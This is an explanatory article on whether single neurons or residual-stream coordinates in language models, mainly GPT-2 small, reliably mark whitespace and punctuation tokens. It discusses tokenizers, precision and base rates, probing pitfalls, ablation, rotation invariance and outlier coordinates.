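# Do single neurons in language models encode whitespace and punctuation?

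## What are tokens, channels and neurons?

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. The text enters as a sequence of short pieces, and each piece becomes a long list of numbers. Each layer of the network does arithmetic that changes these lists, and the model uses the final result to predict the next piece. Researchers who look inside such models often find one number in the list, or one unit in a layer, that takes high values on spaces, line breaks or full stops. Whether it is accurate to call one of these a "line-break neuron" depends a good deal on what counts as a space and what counts as a neuron.

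The running example is GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model OpenAI released in 2019. It is much less capable than current models, but it has the same general design and is small enough for people to inspect its individual numbers.

### How a text becomes tokens

A tokenizer, a program trained separately from the language model, cuts text into pieces called tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries. Most tokenizers get their vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly adds the most frequent pair of neighbours as a new entry, so common words become single tokens and rare words stay split into several.

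The Hugging Face lesson *Training a new tokenizer from an old one* includes GPT-2's tokens for a few words of English and for an indented line of Python. Below, a dot stands for a space and an arrow for the line break before the code.

```
Add the two numbers    Add  ·the  ·two  ·numbers
    return a + b       ↵  ·  ·  ·  ·return  ·a  ·+  ·b
```

Three of the four tokens in the first line begin with a space, but none consists only of a space. According to Hugging Face's documentation, GPT-2's tokenizer treats spaces as parts of tokens, so "the" with a leading space and "the" without one are separate vocabulary entries. In the code, three of the four indentation spaces are separate tokens, and the fourth is part of the "return" token.

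A word's token can include the space before it because of a splitting rule, which Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025) explain in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*. Before any merging, a fixed pattern cuts the text into chunks, and merges cannot cross chunk boundaries. The pattern lets a word take one space in front of it, and when several spaces precede a word, it leaves the last one for the word to take. Nothing about language forces the space to go with the word after it. When Karpathy and Turgutlu run plain byte-pair encoding on a blog post, without the pattern, the first merge joins the letter "e" to the space *after* it. *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* (2025) proposes a different rule that keeps runs of spaces whole, because long runs are common in code.

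So "space" covers several things that a model receives as quite different inputs:

- A leading space, fused to a word. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization*, count 54,409 tokens that start with whitespace in the vocabulary of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. That is more than a third of the vocabulary. Only 441 tokens consist of whitespace alone.
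- A standalone space. GPT-2 produces these mostly inside runs. Qwen2.5 also gives the space before a digit its own token, so "The answer is 9" contains one.
- A run of spaces. In the Python sample that Karpathy and Turgutlu feed to GPT-2's tokenizer, every spare space is token 220, over and over. GPT-4's tokenizer merges the run.
- A tab. It is a different character from the space, with its own token in GPT-2. GPT-4's pattern lets a tab join the word after it, much as a space does.
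- A line break. GPT-2 gives it a token here, but when Hugging Face retrains the tokenizer on Python code, the line break and three spaces of indentation become one token. GPT-4's pattern also allows a punctuation mark to share a token with the line break that follows it.

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared fourteen tokenizers and classed only GPT-2's as keeping every whitespace character separate. Most of the others, including those of Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and GPT-4o, learn from data which runs of whitespace to merge into one token. Phi-3 and Gemma 2 have predefined whitespace tokens of various lengths. Two older multilingual tokenizers, mBERT and XGLM, turn tabs, line breaks and runs of whitespace into a single space before the model receives the text, so no unit in a model that uses them could mark a line break. A finding about "the space" in GPT-2 may therefore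 have no exact counterpart in other models.

Punctuation is slightly simpler. GPT-2's designers blocked merges between letters and punctuation because the vocabulary was filling up with entries like "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", so a full stop never shares a token with a word. Punctuation marks do merge with each other. In the Hugging Face example, a closing bracket plus a colon is one token, and so is a full stop plus a quotation mark. Researchers looking for a "full-stop neuron" have to decide before measuring whether it should respond to a full stop merged with a quotation mark.

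The mix of tokens also depends on the type of text. Averaging over three tokenizers, Li and colleagues found that about 3% of the tokens they sampled from Wikipedia articles were only whitespace, all of them plain spaces. In code, about 15% were only whitespace, and about 95% of those were line breaks or indentation. In the Wikipedia sample, 86% of the content words began with a space. A unit that responds to every leading space would therefore be active on most ordinary English prose, so it would be odd to call it a whitespace detector.

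### From a token to a prediction

The line break in the code above has a vocabulary number that picks out one row of a table. That row is the token's embedding, and in GPT-2 small it has 768 numbers. The model adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position in the text. Neighbouring tokens have not yet influenced the result, and a change of spacing can replace one starting vector with an unrelated one. *TokDrift* (2025) compared code before and after rewrites that altered only spacing or names. At the input layer, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) was almost 0. It rose in the middle layers and fell again at the output.

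From here on the vector is called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Every layer changes it by addition:

h ← h + F(norm(h))

Here h is the vector at one token position and F is either an attention layer or a feed-forward layer. The two alternate, and GPT-2 small has twelve of each. People usually count an attention layer and the feed-forward layer after it as one layer, so they call GPT-2 small a 12-layer model. Attention moves information between positions. For example, it can add information from earlier tokens' vectors to the vector at the line break, but it can't use later tokens. A feed-forward layer works on each position separately.

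The function norm rescales the vector before the layer uses it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, give the form that Meta's Llama models use, leaving out a learned scale that the next weight matrix can absorb:

norm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

where d is the number of coordinates and ‖h‖ is the length of the vector. GPT-2 has an older variant that also subtracts the average of the coordinates. Either way, what a layer receives from one coordinate depends on all the others. With just two coordinates, 3 and 4, the first comes out as 0.85. Change the second to 40 and the first comes out as 0.11, although its own value in the residual stream is still 3. A raw value and its normalised value can therefore tell different stories about the same token.

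After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives one score for each vocabulary entry. A softmax turns the 50,257 scores into probabilities. At the line break in the example, a good model assigns a high probability to a space.

### Coordinates and neurons

A *residual coordinate* is one of the 768 entries of h. It keeps the same index in every layer, so we can compare what coordinate 300 holds after layer 2 with what it holds after layer 9. Every layer can add to it, and it has no nonlinearity of its own.

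A *feed-forward neuron* belongs to a single layer. In GPT-2 its activation is

a = GELU(w · norm(h) + b)

where w is a list of 768 input weights, b is a constant, and GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and sends large negative ones to nearly zero. The neuron then contributes a · v to the residual stream, where v is a list of 768 output weights. The activation itself goes no further than its own layer. Only its effect persists, and that effect can touch every coordinate at once.

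Elhage and colleagues note that a feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. GPT-2 small follows this ratio, with 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, or 36,864 in all. Newer models often use gated neurons, whose activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of which is first passed through a nonlinearity. Sun and colleagues write this activation as SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x), where x is the normalised input and SiLU is a function similar to GELU. A gated neuron's activation can be large in either sign, whereas a GPT-2 neuron's never goes much below zero.

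Papers often use "neuron" for both feed-forward neurons and residual stream coordinates, which causes confusion. Here, "channel" means either one where the difference does not matter. But the difference strongly affects what we should expect to find. The nonlinearity acts on each feed-forward neuron separately, which is some reason to treat the neuron as a unit. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) notes that theory suggests single coordinates of the residual stream should have no special significance, but in practice some do.

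GPT-2 small produces nearly 47,000 numbers for every token, counting all the neurons and the 768 coordinates at the embedding and after each of the 12 layers. With so many numbers, some will correlate with line breaks in a small sample by chance.

### The current token and the next one

The vector at a given position must carry information about the current token and eventually become a prediction of the next one. A channel can serve either purpose. A channel that is active *on* a line break responds to something already in the input, while one that is active just *before* a line break may be part of a prediction, possibly wrong, that the line is about to end.

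Activations alone often can't show whether a channel detects the current token or helps predict the next one. In Python, a line break nearly always follows the closing bracket and colon of a function header, so a channel active on that token might be doing either, and ordinary code hardly ever distinguishes them. Indentation is worse, because on the first two lone spaces in the example, the current token and the next token are both spaces. They differ only at the edges of the run, on the line break, where a space comes next, and on the third lone space, where "return" comes next.

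A neuron can also respond to one token and promote another. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes a type of late-layer neuron that might fire on the token "st" and promote "rag", to help the model spell out "straggler". Calling it an "st" neuron would be misleading about its function, even though it fires on that token.

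Li and colleagues blended the late layers' outputs slightly toward their average in three models, then scored the models' predictions of the token three places ahead in worked solutions to school maths problems. Accuracy on whitespace targets rose from about 2% to between 79% and 95%. This was because the models had started to guess a single space at 70% to 91% of positions, whatever the right answer was, and a space was the most common target. They had not become better at predicting where spaces go. If changing a channel makes a model produce more spaces, that is evidence about the model's output, but not necessarily about how it represents the spaces in its input.

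The balance between the two jobs shifts with depth. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split common words into fragments and checked whether the vector at the last fragment was closest to the whole word's row in the *input* table. (The more usual check uses the output matrix, which shows the model's guess at the next token.) In Llama 2 7B, the match rate rose to more than 80% at layer 15 of 32 and then declined. They suggest this may be because later layers use the vector for prediction. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) had already found signs of this shift. In a model trained to predict the next word, the vectors for "is", "are", "was" and "were" started in separate groups that became mixed over successive layers.

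### What is in doubt

The whole vector holds the token's identity in the early layers. This is true by construction at the embedding, where the vector can be matched to its row in the embedding table. Feucht and colleagues tested the layers after the embedding with linear probes, which are weighted sums over all the coordinates, fitted to identify the current token, a nearby earlier one or the next one. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the current token became hard for the probes to identify within the early layers when it was the last token of a name or of a word split into several tokens, but not otherwise.

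Even there, the information may only have become harder to read. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) starts from a 2026 proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that, under standard random initialisation, two different inputs almost surely never give the same vector at the last token, and that training does not change this. They also built an algorithm that reconstructs the entire input text from that vector. These results concern the whole vector at full precision and give no reason to think that any one entry contains the information.

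A probe over 768 coordinates can detect line breaks even if no coordinate changes much at a line break, because small differences add up. A single coordinate can detect them only if its own value changes enough, so a successful probe does not show that any one coordinate does. GPT-2 small has too few coordinates for each of its 50,257 tokens to have a separate one, but it has enough for line breaks and commas to have one each, so the number of coordinates does not settle the question either.

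The question is whether a token class, such as line breaks, has a signature channel. This would be a single channel, at one layer, with a range of values that it takes on members of the class and on no other tokens. The members of the class must be fixed in advance, and the pattern must hold in prose and in code, near the start of a text and far into it. Responding to line breaks is not enough, because a channel can also respond to many other tokens. If a signature channel exists, whether the model uses it to detect the end of a line is a separate question.

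## What would show that a single channel reliably marks a kind of token?

Neuron 584 in the last layer of GPT-2 small (layer 11, counting from 0) has five public labels on Neuronpedia, a website that collects descriptions of the parts of language models. Users wrote four of them: "the newline token", "space", "whitespace token following punctuation", and a blank between quotation marks. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the fifth, about "format-related texts, such as instructions or addresses". None of the five has a score. They can't all be right, because a line break and a space are different tokens, and a neuron that is active on every line break behaves differently from one that is active only on whitespace after punctuation. It is quite possible, though, that every author saw real examples that fitted the label.

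To find out whether a channel is a signature channel for line breaks, we would need to answer these questions:

- On what share of line breaks does it fire, meaning that its activation passes a chosen threshold?
- What share of its firings are on line breaks?
- Do both figures hold in prose and in code, early and late in a text, after a full stop and after a bare word?
- Do they hold on text that nobody used to find the channel or to set the threshold?
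- Does changing the channel's value change the model's predictions at line breaks?

The effect on predictions is evidence of use, and a signature channel doesn't need it.

### Base rates and thresholds

Suppose 2% of tokens are line breaks, and a neuron fires on 95% of them and on 1% of all other tokens. In 10,000 tokens, it fires on 190 of the 200 line breaks and 98 of the 9,800 other tokens. Only 190 of its 288 firings, or 66%, are on line breaks, because other tokens are so much more common.

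The 95% is the neuron's *recall* and the 66% is its *precision*. If p is the share of tokens in the class, r the recall and f the rate of firing on other tokens, then

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

With r and f fixed, precision depends heavily on how common the class is:

| Class as a share of all tokens | Precision |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 32% |
| 2% | 66% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 26% | 97% |

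The neuron is equally good in every row, and only the text differs. A whitespace neuron with these rates would have a precision of 75% on Wikipedia and 94% on code, given the whitespace shares that Li and colleagues counted (3% and 15%).

The threshold matters about as much. With a stricter threshold, the neuron might fire on 80% of line breaks and 0.1% of other tokens, which raises precision to 94% at the 2% base rate. With a looser one, it might fire on 99% of line breaks but also 5% of other tokens, which lowers precision to 29%. To reach 95% precision and 95% recall, the neuron can fire on only about one in a thousand other tokens.

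Researchers often combine precision and recall into the F1 score, their harmonic mean. It is 0.78 for the original neuron, 0.87 with the stricter threshold and 0.45 with the looser one. Plain accuracy is nearly useless here because a neuron that never fires classifies 98% of tokens correctly, compared with 98.9% for the original neuron.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 such measures. They took correct labels and either deleted half of them at random or added one false label for every true one. A sound measure should give a worse score after either change. F1, ordinary correlation and three others passed. Accuracy failed, and so did AUC, the chance that a random member of the class gets a higher activation than a random non-member, mainly because of rare classes. If we treat the example neuron as either on or off, its AUC is 0.97, even though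 a third of its firings are wrong.

### Sparse probing

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) tests what single neurons can do by limiting a linear probe to k neurons. At k = 1, the probe applies a cut-off to one neuron's activation, so a good score means that this neuron separates the class by itself, at least in the data tested.

They labelled tokens or passages for some feature and recorded the activations of one feed-forward layer, after the nonlinearity. Then they ranked the neurons. The simplest ranking uses the difference between a neuron's average activation where the feature is present and its average elsewhere. They fitted a classifier to the top k neurons and scored it on held-out text. Slower ways of choosing the neurons, including one whose choice can be proved optimal, did about equally well.

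The experiments covered more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, an open family from the research group EleutherAI. The smallest has 70 million parameters and 12,288 neurons, and the largest has 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons. Most of the features, such as the programming language of a file, parts of speech and the occupation of a named person, have little to do with the form of a token. Eleven concern form, including whether a token begins with a space, contains any whitespace, consists only of whitespace, or is not alphanumeric, and others concern capitals and digits. None of the eleven is specific to line breaks or commas. Outside these eleven, the parts of speech include punctuation, and another set of features includes the ends of sentences.

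Averaged over all models and features, the held-out F1 scores were:

| Neurons used | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by difference in averages | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Chosen at random | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.76 |

One well-chosen neuron therefore achieves most of the performance of eight. But a random neuron already scores 0.57, so 0.83 is less impressive than it looks. The figures are also slightly optimistic because they come from the best layer for each feature, chosen using the same held-out score. And we can't tell from an average over 100 features how well the best whitespace neuron did.

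Base rates are a bigger problem. In the data for the eleven form features, 26% of the examples were positive. The neuron in the worked example would have an F1 of 0.96 at that rate, but 0.78 in text where its class is 2% of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues had this problem with a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers. Its F1 was above 0.95 in the probing data, but titles accounted for less than half of its firings in full documents. Most of the other firings were on section headings, which the random negative examples had hardly included.

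A neuron's errors can help refine its label. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to a broader class than the one tested, or to several unrelated things, whereas high precision with low recall suggests that it responds to a narrower class. If neuron 584 fired on line breaks after punctuation and on almost nothing else, it would detect line breaks with high precision but mediocre recall, and "line break" would be too broad a label.

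There is also some reason to expect no dedicated neuron at all. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that mark particular prefixes and suffixes, and found that probes on small sets of neurons did poorly, although a probe over many neurons was fairly accurate. They guess that a token's embedding already contains the properties of that single token, so the model gains little by computing them again. That argument applies to whitespace too, but I wouldn't put much weight on it, since they did find neurons that always fire on sentence-ending punctuation.

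### Why the strongest examples mislead

People usually describe a neuron by looking at the text on which it is most active, but this can miss nearly everything else the neuron responds to. In the smallest Pythia model, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that fires on "factors" in "prime factors" and on many unrelated phrases. When they searched 10 billion tokens for its strongest activations, 16 of the top 20 were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe".

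Top examples also can't show that a label is too broad. If a neuron fires only on line breaks, then "line break", "whitespace" and "formatting" all fit every one of its top examples. To choose between them, we have to look at spaces and tabs on which the neuron did not fire. Oikarinen and colleagues make this point with a neuron that responds to cats and dogs, for which the label "animal" gets a perfect score if the test leaves out other animals, such as bears.

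Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked for both kinds of error in 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. All the labels had scored highly on a test that used five top examples and five random ones. On new sentences, the neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fitted their labels, and only 50% of the strings they fired on fitted the label. (The paper calls the first figure precision and the second recall, the reverse of the usage here.) Some labels were too vague to test properly. For example, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" doesn't make clear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark.

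A label that fits one collection of text can also fail on another. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) studied BERT, an older Google model that processes a whole sentence at once. It treated as a neuron each of the 768 coordinates of the final-layer vector at a special marker in front of each sentence. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated coordinate 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they were about someone taking an object out of a pocket or a bag.

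Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a single coordinate, compared with 14% of the sets chosen at random. But they also found one in 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction, which is an arbitrary mixture of all the coordinates, so finding a pattern is little evidence that a single coordinate is special. A coordinate had 2.5 different patterns on average across four datasets.

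Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three reasons. Each dataset occupies its own region of the vector space, so the most extreme sentences along any direction come from a different region in each dataset. BERT puts similar sentences close together, so those sentences tend to resemble each other whatever the direction encodes. Annotators also sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

Annotators imagining patterns is less of a problem for line breaks, because a program can check whether a token is one. But the results can still depend on the dataset. In a single dataset, 23% to 30% of the pairings between a coordinate and a common token showed a steady trend, meaning the token became more frequent, or less, as the coordinate's value rose. Only 1.9% showed a steady trend in all four datasets. The double quotation mark had the most such trends, with 125 coordinates. So a coordinate can have a real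 and repeatable relation to a punctuation mark even when more than a hundred other coordinates are also related to that mark.

### Chance matches and common tokens

Looking for a line-break neuron in GPT-2 small means testing 36,864 candidates. Suppose we check each one on five line breaks and five other tokens. A neuron that fired at random on half of all tokens would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of firing on all five line breaks and none of the other tokens. If every neuron behaved like that, we would expect 36 to pass the test by chance. With ten tokens of each kind, the expected number drops to about 0.04.

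We can rule out chance fairly easily if we choose the neuron and its threshold on one set of texts and measure its performance on another. Training the model again gives a further check, because a chance match would be unlikely to recur. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points, over 100 million tokens, and found that 1% to 5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently fired on the same inputs. Failure to recur proves less, because a neuron could be a good line-break detector in only one model.

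Line breaks are among the most common tokens, and most vocabulary entries are rare, so a neuron that responds to *any* common token would separate line breaks almost perfectly from a random sample of the vocabulary. Testing on more text does not remove this confound. The comparison has to include tokens of similar frequency, such as commas and "the". Gurnee and colleagues describe the same problem with a probe for politicians, which may pick out a neuron for people in general if the negative examples are random tokens.

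The more neurons a probe uses, the more easily it can score well on labels unrelated to them. When Huang and colleagues fitted a probe to one randomly chosen neuron, it reached an F1 of 0.29 on labels unrelated to that neuron. With 16 random neurons it reached 0.69, close to the 0.73 for 16 neurons whose labels did match.

### Changing the channel

Evidence that a channel marks a kind of token does not establish that the model uses the channel. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) compared the information neurons encode with the information the model uses and found that the two differ. The usual test for use is ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with zero or with its average. A more specific test is to run the model on two texts that differ only in whether a line break or a comma appears at one point, and copy the neuron's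 value from one run into the other. If the model relies on that neuron to tell the two apart, its prediction should move toward the one it makes for the text the value came from.

Huang and colleagues ran swaps of this kind on tasks involving numbers, verbs and places. Changing one neuron did not change the model's behaviour in the expected way on any task, and the smallest groups that worked had hundreds of neurons. They did not test whitespace, which may be simpler.

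Any such test needs random neurons for comparison. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) ablated neurons associated with the "agent" role, the one who performs an action. This changed the score for that role by −9.4% in GPT-2 Small, compared with +0.1% for random neurons, but by only −0.8% in GPT-2 Medium, which is about three times as large. Gurnee and colleagues saw a similar decline with size. Setting a neuron that responds to French text to zero raised the prediction error on French by 8% in the smallest Pythia model, while ablating one neuron in the largest raised it by 0.2%. So a weak effect in a large model is poor evidence that a neuron detects nothing, since other neurons may carry the same information.

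### Deciding between the labels of neuron 584

Three of the labels make different predictions about a handful of simple cases. Here "space" means a token that is only a space.

| Current token | "the newline token" | "space" | "whitespace token following punctuation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line break after a full stop | fires | silent | fires |
| Line break after a bare word, as in a heading | fires | silent | silent |
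| Lone space after a full stop, where a writer typed two | silent | fires | fires |
| Lone space inside indentation | silent | fires | silent |

The label with a blank between quotation marks could belong with either of the first two labels, because web pages normally display a line break inside running text as a space. The "format-related texts" label describes context, so if it is correct, the neuron should also fire on ordinary words in an address.

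A few hundred examples of each case, from different documents, would provide much of the evidence. If the neuron doesn't fire on any of 300 lone spaces, its true rate of firing on them is probably below 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 examples. Calculating the neuron's precision would also require its firing rate on all tokens in ordinary text.

Neuron 584 in GPT-2 small may also respond to repetition, which none of the labels mentions. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) fed the model 100 tokens of web text followed by the same 100 tokens again. The neuron's average activation changed substantially on the second copy. When they disabled an attention head that helps the model continue repeated text, the neuron's activation fell. Lists, addresses and code have many line breaks and a lot of repetition,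 so a neuron that responds to repetition could easily look like a line-break neuron in such text. Stolfo and colleagues did not compare line breaks with other tokens, so the neuron may respond to both. To separate the two, each case in the table should appear in both new and repeated text.

Their work also complicates the ablation test. They class neuron 584 as one of six "entropy neurons" in GPT-2 small. These neurons have large output weights, but the weights point almost entirely along directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero, so they have little direct effect on any token's score. Instead, they change the length of the final vector, which the last normalisation step turns into more or less confident predictions across the whole vocabulary. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), ablating three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered the entropy of the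 predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, by more than 3% but changed the prediction error by only 0.1%.

A useful test of whether neuron 584 is tied to line breaks would compare the effect of ablating it there with the effect at other tokens where it is equally active. A change in the model's confidence at line breaks would not be enough evidence, because ablation could cause the same change at any token where the neuron is active.

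## Why should one coordinate of the residual stream mean anything?

The tests proposed for neuron 584 would work equally well on a coordinate of the residual stream. Some coordinates stand out in trained models, although the model's design gives a mathematical reason to expect a coordinate to fail these tests. Nothing in the design makes coordinate 300 a better place to store something than an arbitrary mixture of all 768 coordinates.

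### The rotation argument

Every layer reads the residual stream through one matrix of weights and writes to it through another. We can therefore rotate the stream, adjust the matrices to compensate, and get a model that computes exactly the same function:

1. Choose a rotation R, a 768 × 768 matrix that changes the directions of vectors but not their lengths or the angles between them. Multiply the embeddings by R, so that the stream starts as Rh instead of h.
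2. Normalisation divides by the vector's length, which R leaves alone, so norm(Rh) = R norm(h).
3. Replace each reading matrix W_in with W_in Rᵀ, where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation. The layer then computes W_in Rᵀ R norm(h) = W_in norm(h), so every neuron has the same activation as before.
4. Replace each writing matrix W_out with R W_out. The layer now adds RF instead of F, and the sum is R(h + F).
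5. Adjust the output matrix in the same way as the reading matrices. The scores for the next token don't change.

*QuaRot* (2024) uses this freedom to make models easier to compress. *ARO* (2026) points out that the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must share the same R. GPT-2 is a slight exception because its normalisation subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out the direction with equal weight on every coordinate. Because the weights are equal, that direction gives no reason to expect coordinate 300 to differ from coordinate 301.

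A two-coordinate example, ignoring normalisation, shows what a rotation does to a signature channel. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 on line breaks and 0 elsewhere, the second is 1 in code and 0 in prose, and we rotate by 45°.

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Line break in prose | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Line break in code | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Other token in prose | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
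| Other token in code | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |

Before the rotation, the first coordinate is a perfect signature channel for line breaks. Afterwards it is 0 both on line breaks in code and on other tokens in prose, and the second coordinate has a similar problem. A neuron whose input weights were (5, 0) now has weights (3.54, 3.54), and its weighted sum is still 5 on every line break and 0 on every other token. The rotated model makes the same predictions as the original, even though neither coordinate identifies line breaks on its own.

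With 768 coordinates, most rotations spread a signal across so many of them that each carries little of it. Suppose the model represents line breaks by adding a vector of length 1 in an arbitrary direction. The squares of the vector's entries must sum to 1, so adding it typically shifts a coordinate by about 1/√768, or 0.036, and even the largest shift is usually only about 0.12. A probe that uses all the coordinates can still recover the full shift of 1.

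A coordinate's index may also mean nothing outside its own model. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes that models with the same architecture but different random starts compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream. If so, finding a coordinate that encodes line breaks in one model would not tell us which coordinate to check in another.

### Why feed-forward neurons are different

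We can't rotate the neurons inside a feed-forward layer in this way, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. ReLU, a simpler relative of GELU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so two neurons with inputs 1 and −1 have activations 1 and 0. If we first rotate the inputs by 45°, they become 1.41 and 0, ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. We can still reorder the neurons, so their numbering is arbitrary.

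In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a basis privileged if the architecture's rotation-sensitive operations make features tend to align with its axes. Feed-forward activations have a privileged basis in this sense, but a layer's outputs to the residual stream do not.

Arora and colleagues also looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make it continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They ranked the parts by estimated effect, kept the top ones and set the others to their average values. To preserve the behavior, they needed to keep about a hundredth as many feed-forward neurons as individual coordinates of the layers' outputs. They suggest that the privileged basis explains the difference. The task tested grammar, so the result doesn't show that a line-break neuron exists, but it is a good reason to look among the neurons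 first.

### Coordinates that stand out

In large language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream have much larger values than the rest, which the rotation argument alone would not predict. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues found this while trying to store the numbers inside language models in 8 bits (*LLM.int8()*, 2022). With so few bits, a single value of 60 forces the values that can be stored to be about 0.47 apart, so −0.10 and 0.08 both become zero. Values of this size caused methods that had worked on small models to fail on large ones.

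A coordinate counted as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% or more of the token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six coordinates. Setting the outlier coordinates to zero raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its prediction error, by 600% to 1,000%. Setting the same number of random coordinates to zero raised it by about 0.1%.

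So the model depends heavily on these coordinates, but that doesn't make them good markers of a token class. In models of this size, the outliers affect about 75% of token positions. If line breaks are 2% of tokens, a coordinate that is huge on 75% of tokens can't mark them with a precision above 2.7%, even if it is huge on every line break. (Massive activations, a more extreme phenomenon, occur at far fewer tokens, including some full stops and line breaks.)

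Dettmers (2022), in *LLM int8 and Emergent Features*, suggests a different function for the outliers, though he describes this account as more speculative than the paper. A coordinate that is always large and of the same sign works like a constant. A later layer can multiply it by a suitable weight to push an unwanted feature below zero, where the nonlinearity removes it. This would explain why the model needs the coordinate on so many unrelated tokens.

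### The kurtosis test

In their 2023 study of privileged bases, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic asked why these large values line up with single coordinates. Even if a model needs a large constant, the rotation argument doesn't explain why that constant would be in one coordinate instead of spread over all of them. They studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 at least once in a test set of about 131,000 tokens.

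Any threshold such as 6 is somewhat arbitrary, so they also used kurtosis, which measures how much a set of numbers is dominated by its extreme values. For the coordinates x₁ to x_d of the vector at one token, with average μ, it is

kurtosis = mean of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / (mean of (xᵢ − μ)²)²

Without a privileged basis, the expected kurtosis is 3. If the axes are arbitrary, each feature points in a random direction, and the entries of a random direction in a space with many dimensions look like draws from a normal distribution. The full vector is a sum of such features. Sums of normally distributed numbers are also normally distributed, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

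A single outlier can raise the kurtosis far above 3. If 767 coordinates look like draws from a standard normal distribution and the last one is 60, the kurtosis is about 520. Elhage and colleagues also found a kurtosis far above 3 in the real model, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same vectors.

A high kurtosis therefore shows that the axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule this out, since features aligned with the axes would give the same result if their strengths were normally distributed. The test would also miss a modest signature channel. A coordinate that rose from 0 to 2 on line breaks could be quite useful for detecting line breaks, yet it would hardly affect the kurtosis of a vector with 768 entries.

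### What singles out the axes?

Elhage and colleagues tested two possible causes. The first was LayerNorm, GPT-2's form of normalisation, which has a separate learned scale for each coordinate. They replaced it with a version that has one scale for the whole vector and doesn't subtract the average. The model performed just as well, and its kurtosis was at least as high.

The second was rounding. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, they rotated a trained model and adjusted its matrices as in the steps above. The prediction error barely changed, and by less than it varies between training runs with different random starts. So the finished model doesn't need its axes, but they could still matter during training. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained two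 more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers:

- With one *shared* rotation for all layers, the stream had a kurtosis of about 3. But when they looked at the vectors in the axes that the layers used for their calculations, the outliers were back, about as strong as in the original model.
- With *independent* rotations, a different one for every read and write, the stream again had a kurtosis of about 3, and the layers' own axes had only slight outliers, mainly in the early layers.

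Both models performed as well as the original, which is evidence against the rounding explanation. The outliers seem to build up when many layers use the same axes.

That left Adam, the optimiser, the rule that changes the weights during training. The simplest such rule, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, the effect of that weight on the error. Adam also divides each change by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so weights with small gradients still change.

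Suppose two weights have gradients of 10 and 0.1. On its first step, Adam moves both by the same amount. If we rotate the weights by 45°, the gradients become 7.0 and 7.1, and Adam again moves both by the same amount. But when we rotate this step back to the original coordinates, only the first weight has moved. SGD would move the first weight 100 times as far as the second, with or without the rotation. Singh (2026) explains in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that Adam differs because it squares each gradient entry separately, and squaring and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring.

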